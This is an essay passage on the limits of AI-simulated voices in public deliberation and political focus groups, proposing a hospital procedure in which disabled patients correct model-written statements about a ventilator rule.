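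$$\max_{\tau,\,Q}\ \mathcal{L}\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_{\omega\sim f(\pi,\tau)}\,Q(\omega),\ \mathbb{E}_{\omega\sim f(\tilde\pi,\tau)}\,Q(\omega)\Bigr),$$

where $f$ gives the probabilities of the possible final statements and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between the two averages. The maximum picks out the procedure and the set of values for which the representatives do worst.

When trained models wrote one or all of a group's criticisms, the final statements lost little or none of their estimated value. But another model estimated that value, and no participant got to judge their own representative. The mediating model also tended to disregard unusual criticisms, so replacing one person changed the final statement much less than replacing the whole group, even when the substitute was poor.

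If a procedure ignores your input, a model could write nonsense on your behalf without changing the result, and any definition of representation based on outcomes would count it as a perfect representative. Taking the worst case over many procedures guards against this in theory, but the experiment by Jarrett and colleagues used only one mediator. The definition also measures how closely the outcomes match, but not whether the person had any influence over them. Jarrett and colleagues intend their models for simulating and improving procedures, not for replacing human accountability. If someone did use the models in a real decision, letting participants edit or veto a criticism before the model submitted it would give them more control.

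Simulated focus groups replace people most completely, because they consult nobody. *Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) sets out when a political party could responsibly use one. If the party wants to learn how voters form and justify their views in conversation, the paper rules out simulation, however low the stakes. If the party wants to compare options, such as three campaign messages, the requirements depend on the stakes. Personas written from a prompt are good enough for internal brainstorming. For choices the party can reverse, the simulation should draw on data about real voters, and people should help correct its assumptions. Before something like paid advertising, the party must also test the result on real people.

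They illustrate this with an invented campaign. Simulated swing voters respond most to message A but raise doubts about its credibility. Real voters have different doubts and respond most to message B, which the party then chooses.

Moral reflection resembles the conversations for which Novelli and colleagues rule out simulation, because people engage in it partly to find out how they justify their views and whether they still hold those views after discussing them. Under their rules, a hospital could use simulated patients to find confusing sentences in a leaflet about its ventilator rule, but not to learn what patients consider fair.

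Some of their other warnings also apply to hospitals. A leader who dislikes one result can rerun the simulation until it gives a result they prefer. Staff who stop running real groups may lose the skill of interpreting them, such as telling polite agreement from genuine agreement. More faithful simulations also tend to need more personal data, which should be used only with people's consent. A hospital that can interview a patient for two hours, as Park and colleagues did with their participants, can usually ask the patient about ventilators directly.

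Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies political campaigns, describes another danger in an interview for *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026). If leaders use AI to find out what the public thinks and then repeat the results to the public, people's sense of reality may come to be based on something artificial. People might even adopt opinions that a simulation had wrongly attributed to them, which would make the simulation accurate.

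### Letting people correct their simulated voices

A hospital could combine the better parts of these designs by using simulated voices to prepare a meeting and having members of the groups correct them. Take a committee that wants to hear from disabled patients about its ventilator rule. It invites twelve of them and proceeds as follows:

1. The patients say whether the committee is asking the right question, and whether they agree to let a model write in the voice of disabled patients.
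2. Each patient writes down their own concerns before reading any simulated text.
3. The model writes 20 short statements that disabled patients might make about the rule.
4. The patients mark each statement as fair, in need of correction, or wrong, and add whatever is missing.
5. The committee receives the corrected statements and the additions. The patients attend the meeting and vote on the recommendation, and the simulated voices have no vote.

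The private writing keeps the model from setting the terms of the discussion. It also gives the patients time to think. In *When Does Deliberation Begin*, Goodin and Niemeyer count internal reflection as part of political deliberation, alongside public discussion. In the fourth step, patients should record separately whether they agree with a statement, because someone may recognise a view as common among disabled people and still reject it. If the patients disagree about a correction, the committee should see both versions.

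A simulated patient might say that she fears becoming a burden. Several of the real patients might cross this out and object instead to the survival score, as the simulated disability-rights advocate did in Zohny's debates. Another real patient, who uses a ventilator at home, might ask whether the hospital could give her machine to someone else if she were admitted. If no simulated voice had raised this concern, the committee would learn of it only by asking her.

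The committee can still consider a rejected statement as an argument if it no longer attributes the statement to disabled patients. The twelve patients who volunteered to make corrections can't speak for all disabled people, and they may have more free time or stronger views than most. But unlike the model, they can explain a correction from experience, and other patients can challenge what they say.

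Unanimous approval of the 20 statements wouldn't show that the procedure had worked, because the patients might just be polite. To find out, the organisers could mix in ten false statements based on outsiders' stereotypes, after warning the patients that some of the text is deliberately wrong. If the patients catch a share $r$ of the planted errors and correct $c$ of the model's own statements, then the model's text probably contained about

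$$\frac{c}{r}$$

errors in total. If they catch six of the ten and correct three of the model's statements, the estimate is $3/0.6 = 5$, so about two errors remain. This assumes that the model's errors are as easy to spot as the planted ones. They may well be subtler, in which case more than two remain.

The hospital would also need to know whether the simulated voices added anything. It could randomly assign some groups of patients to start from simulated statements and others from an ordinary briefing, and give both the same amount of time. Disabled patients who were in neither kind of group would then read all the concerns the groups raised, without knowing where each came from, and pick out the ones that matter to them. If the groups with simulated statements raised more of the concerns picked out, the voices helped. If those groups raised fewer concerns that the model hadn't already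 mentioned, the simulated text probably narrowed their thinking, even if they enjoyed the process.

Finally, the corrections must be able to change the decision. After reading the question about home machines, the committee might exempt patients' own ventilators from the rule, or decline to and explain why to the woman who asked. Either response would show that it had taken her question seriously. If the committee would have adopted the same rule for the same reasons whatever the patients wrote, the patients had no influence on it, however accurate their simulated voices became.
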